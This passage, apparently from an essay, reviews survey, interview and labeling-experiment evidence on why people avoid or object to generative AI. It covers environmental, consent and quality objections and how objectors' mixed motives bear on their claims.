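Surveys can show whether people who avoid the tools give environmental or ethical reasons, but the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Verasight's *"I don't need it" is the top reason Americans skip AI* reports a summer 2025 survey with a sample of 517. It asked non-users, "What are your main reasons for not using AI products today?" The most common answers were not needing them (53%) and not trusting them (38%), followed by privacy (30%) and effects on society (27%). Only 12% chose environmental impacts.

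None of the published answer options mentioned training data. Someone who avoided AI because companies had used authors' work without permission would have had to pick distrust, effects on society or "some other reason", and only 3% chose that last option. The survey therefore cannot show how common the consent objection is.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans who never use chatbots whether various factors were a major reason, a minor reason or no reason for not using them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% and a minor one for 23%. Concern about how companies would use their personal information was a major reason for 54% and a minor one for 24%. Since 83% gave the first reason and 79% the second, at least 62% must have given both. Pew also found that 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

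An open question doesn't suggest reasons to respondents. When scientists did not regularly program with the tools, O'Brien and colleagues reminded them of this and asked, "Why do you think this is?" Of the 210 who wrote an answer, 45 (21%) gave ethical reasons, which included environmental harm and "theft". This is probably the best evidence here that some people hold these objections without prompting. But the respondents were volunteers, nearly all at American universities, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

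Inflection AI's *Taking no seriously* is more sceptical. It reports that 62% of people ticked environmental concern when they saw it on a list, but barely 7% raised it themselves. Inflection, which develops AI, concludes that people cite the environment as a respectable way to express a vaguer distrust of AI companies. That may be true of some people. But a list also reminds people of concerns they really have, and those who answer in their own words often stop after one or two, so the gap cannot show which explanation is right.

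What people do is better evidence than their survey answers. In *Relief or displacement?* (2025), an interview study of American teachers, one elementary school teacher said she had used generative AI more until she saw how much water it took, and then "pulled back". She had presumably found it useful, and she gave no sign that the output had got worse. Only a few of the teachers gave environmental reasons for their reluctance.

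Other people object to AI for several reasons at once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *3 reasons kids hate AI*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting on teenagers who refuse to use it. Their recurring complaints were that AI devalues art, makes people lazy, harms the environment and is fake. At least two of these complaints would still apply if the output were perfect.

Artists' views can be just as mixed. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports that, of about 250 artists, 61% agreed with the statement "I see AI models as a threat to art workers" and 46% agreed that AI art models are a positive development in art. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some artists must hold both views. Since 81% wanted developers to disclose in detail which art they had used for training, many who saw no threat or were unsure must have wanted this too.

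Surveys of non-users also miss people who, like White and Bowman, object to the tools but have used them anyway. These people may be the clearest examples of objectors who separate their ethical objections from their judgment of output quality, because they know from experience what the tools are good for.

### What labels reveal

Experiments with labels can show whether people judge the work itself or where they think it came from. In a 2023 study by Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues, people rated pictures that were all made by an image generator but randomly labeled as the work of a human or an AI. On average, people rated the pictures higher for beauty, profundity and worth when the label credited a human.

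Because the labels were random, the difference cannot come from anything visible in the pictures. This result casts some doubt on complaints about quality, since a person who dislikes how companies build image generators may sincerely see a worse picture when the label mentions AI and then report a flaw that is not there.

The experiment does not show why people marked the pictures down. They might have objected to training without consent, but they might also have valued human effort or expected AI pictures to be poor. A researcher could separate the first motive from the others by adding two labels, one crediting an AI trained only on pictures whose artists had agreed and the other an AI trained without asking. If ratings were equally low for both, consent would have little to do with it. If ratings recovered for the AI trained with consent, people would be considering how the developer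 had treated the artists.

Even that would measure a reaction to a picture, not a considered moral view. Someone may admire a picture and still refuse to buy it, as people do with ivory carvings.

The readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues did not know which passages came from a model, so the experiment cannot show whether they would still prefer the model's passages if these were labeled. The researchers suggest that courts might require prominent disclosure as a condition of fair use, in the hope that readers would return to human authors if AI text were labeled. But they warn that readers might still choose an AI-written book if it were much cheaper.

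### Mixed motives

Suppose an illustrator says she opposes image generators because they were trained on artists' work without consent, but she also dislikes the pictures and fears losing her job. Even if consent were just an excuse, her motives would not affect whether the company asked permission or whether it should have. Executives at AI companies have far more money at stake than she does, and their arguments for fair use also deserve an answer on the merits.

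Her motives do matter when she asks people to take her word for something. If she says clients have stopped commissioning her because of AI, a careful listener would want to see her invoices, just as they would want to see the measurements behind a company's efficiency claims.

An objector's motives also help to predict what would satisfy her. If her main concern is consent, she might be willing to use a model trained only on licensed pictures. If she fears for her job, a licensed model threatens it as much as any other, and the threat grows as the model's output improves. A developer hoping to win her over should find out which concern she has before spending years negotiating licences.
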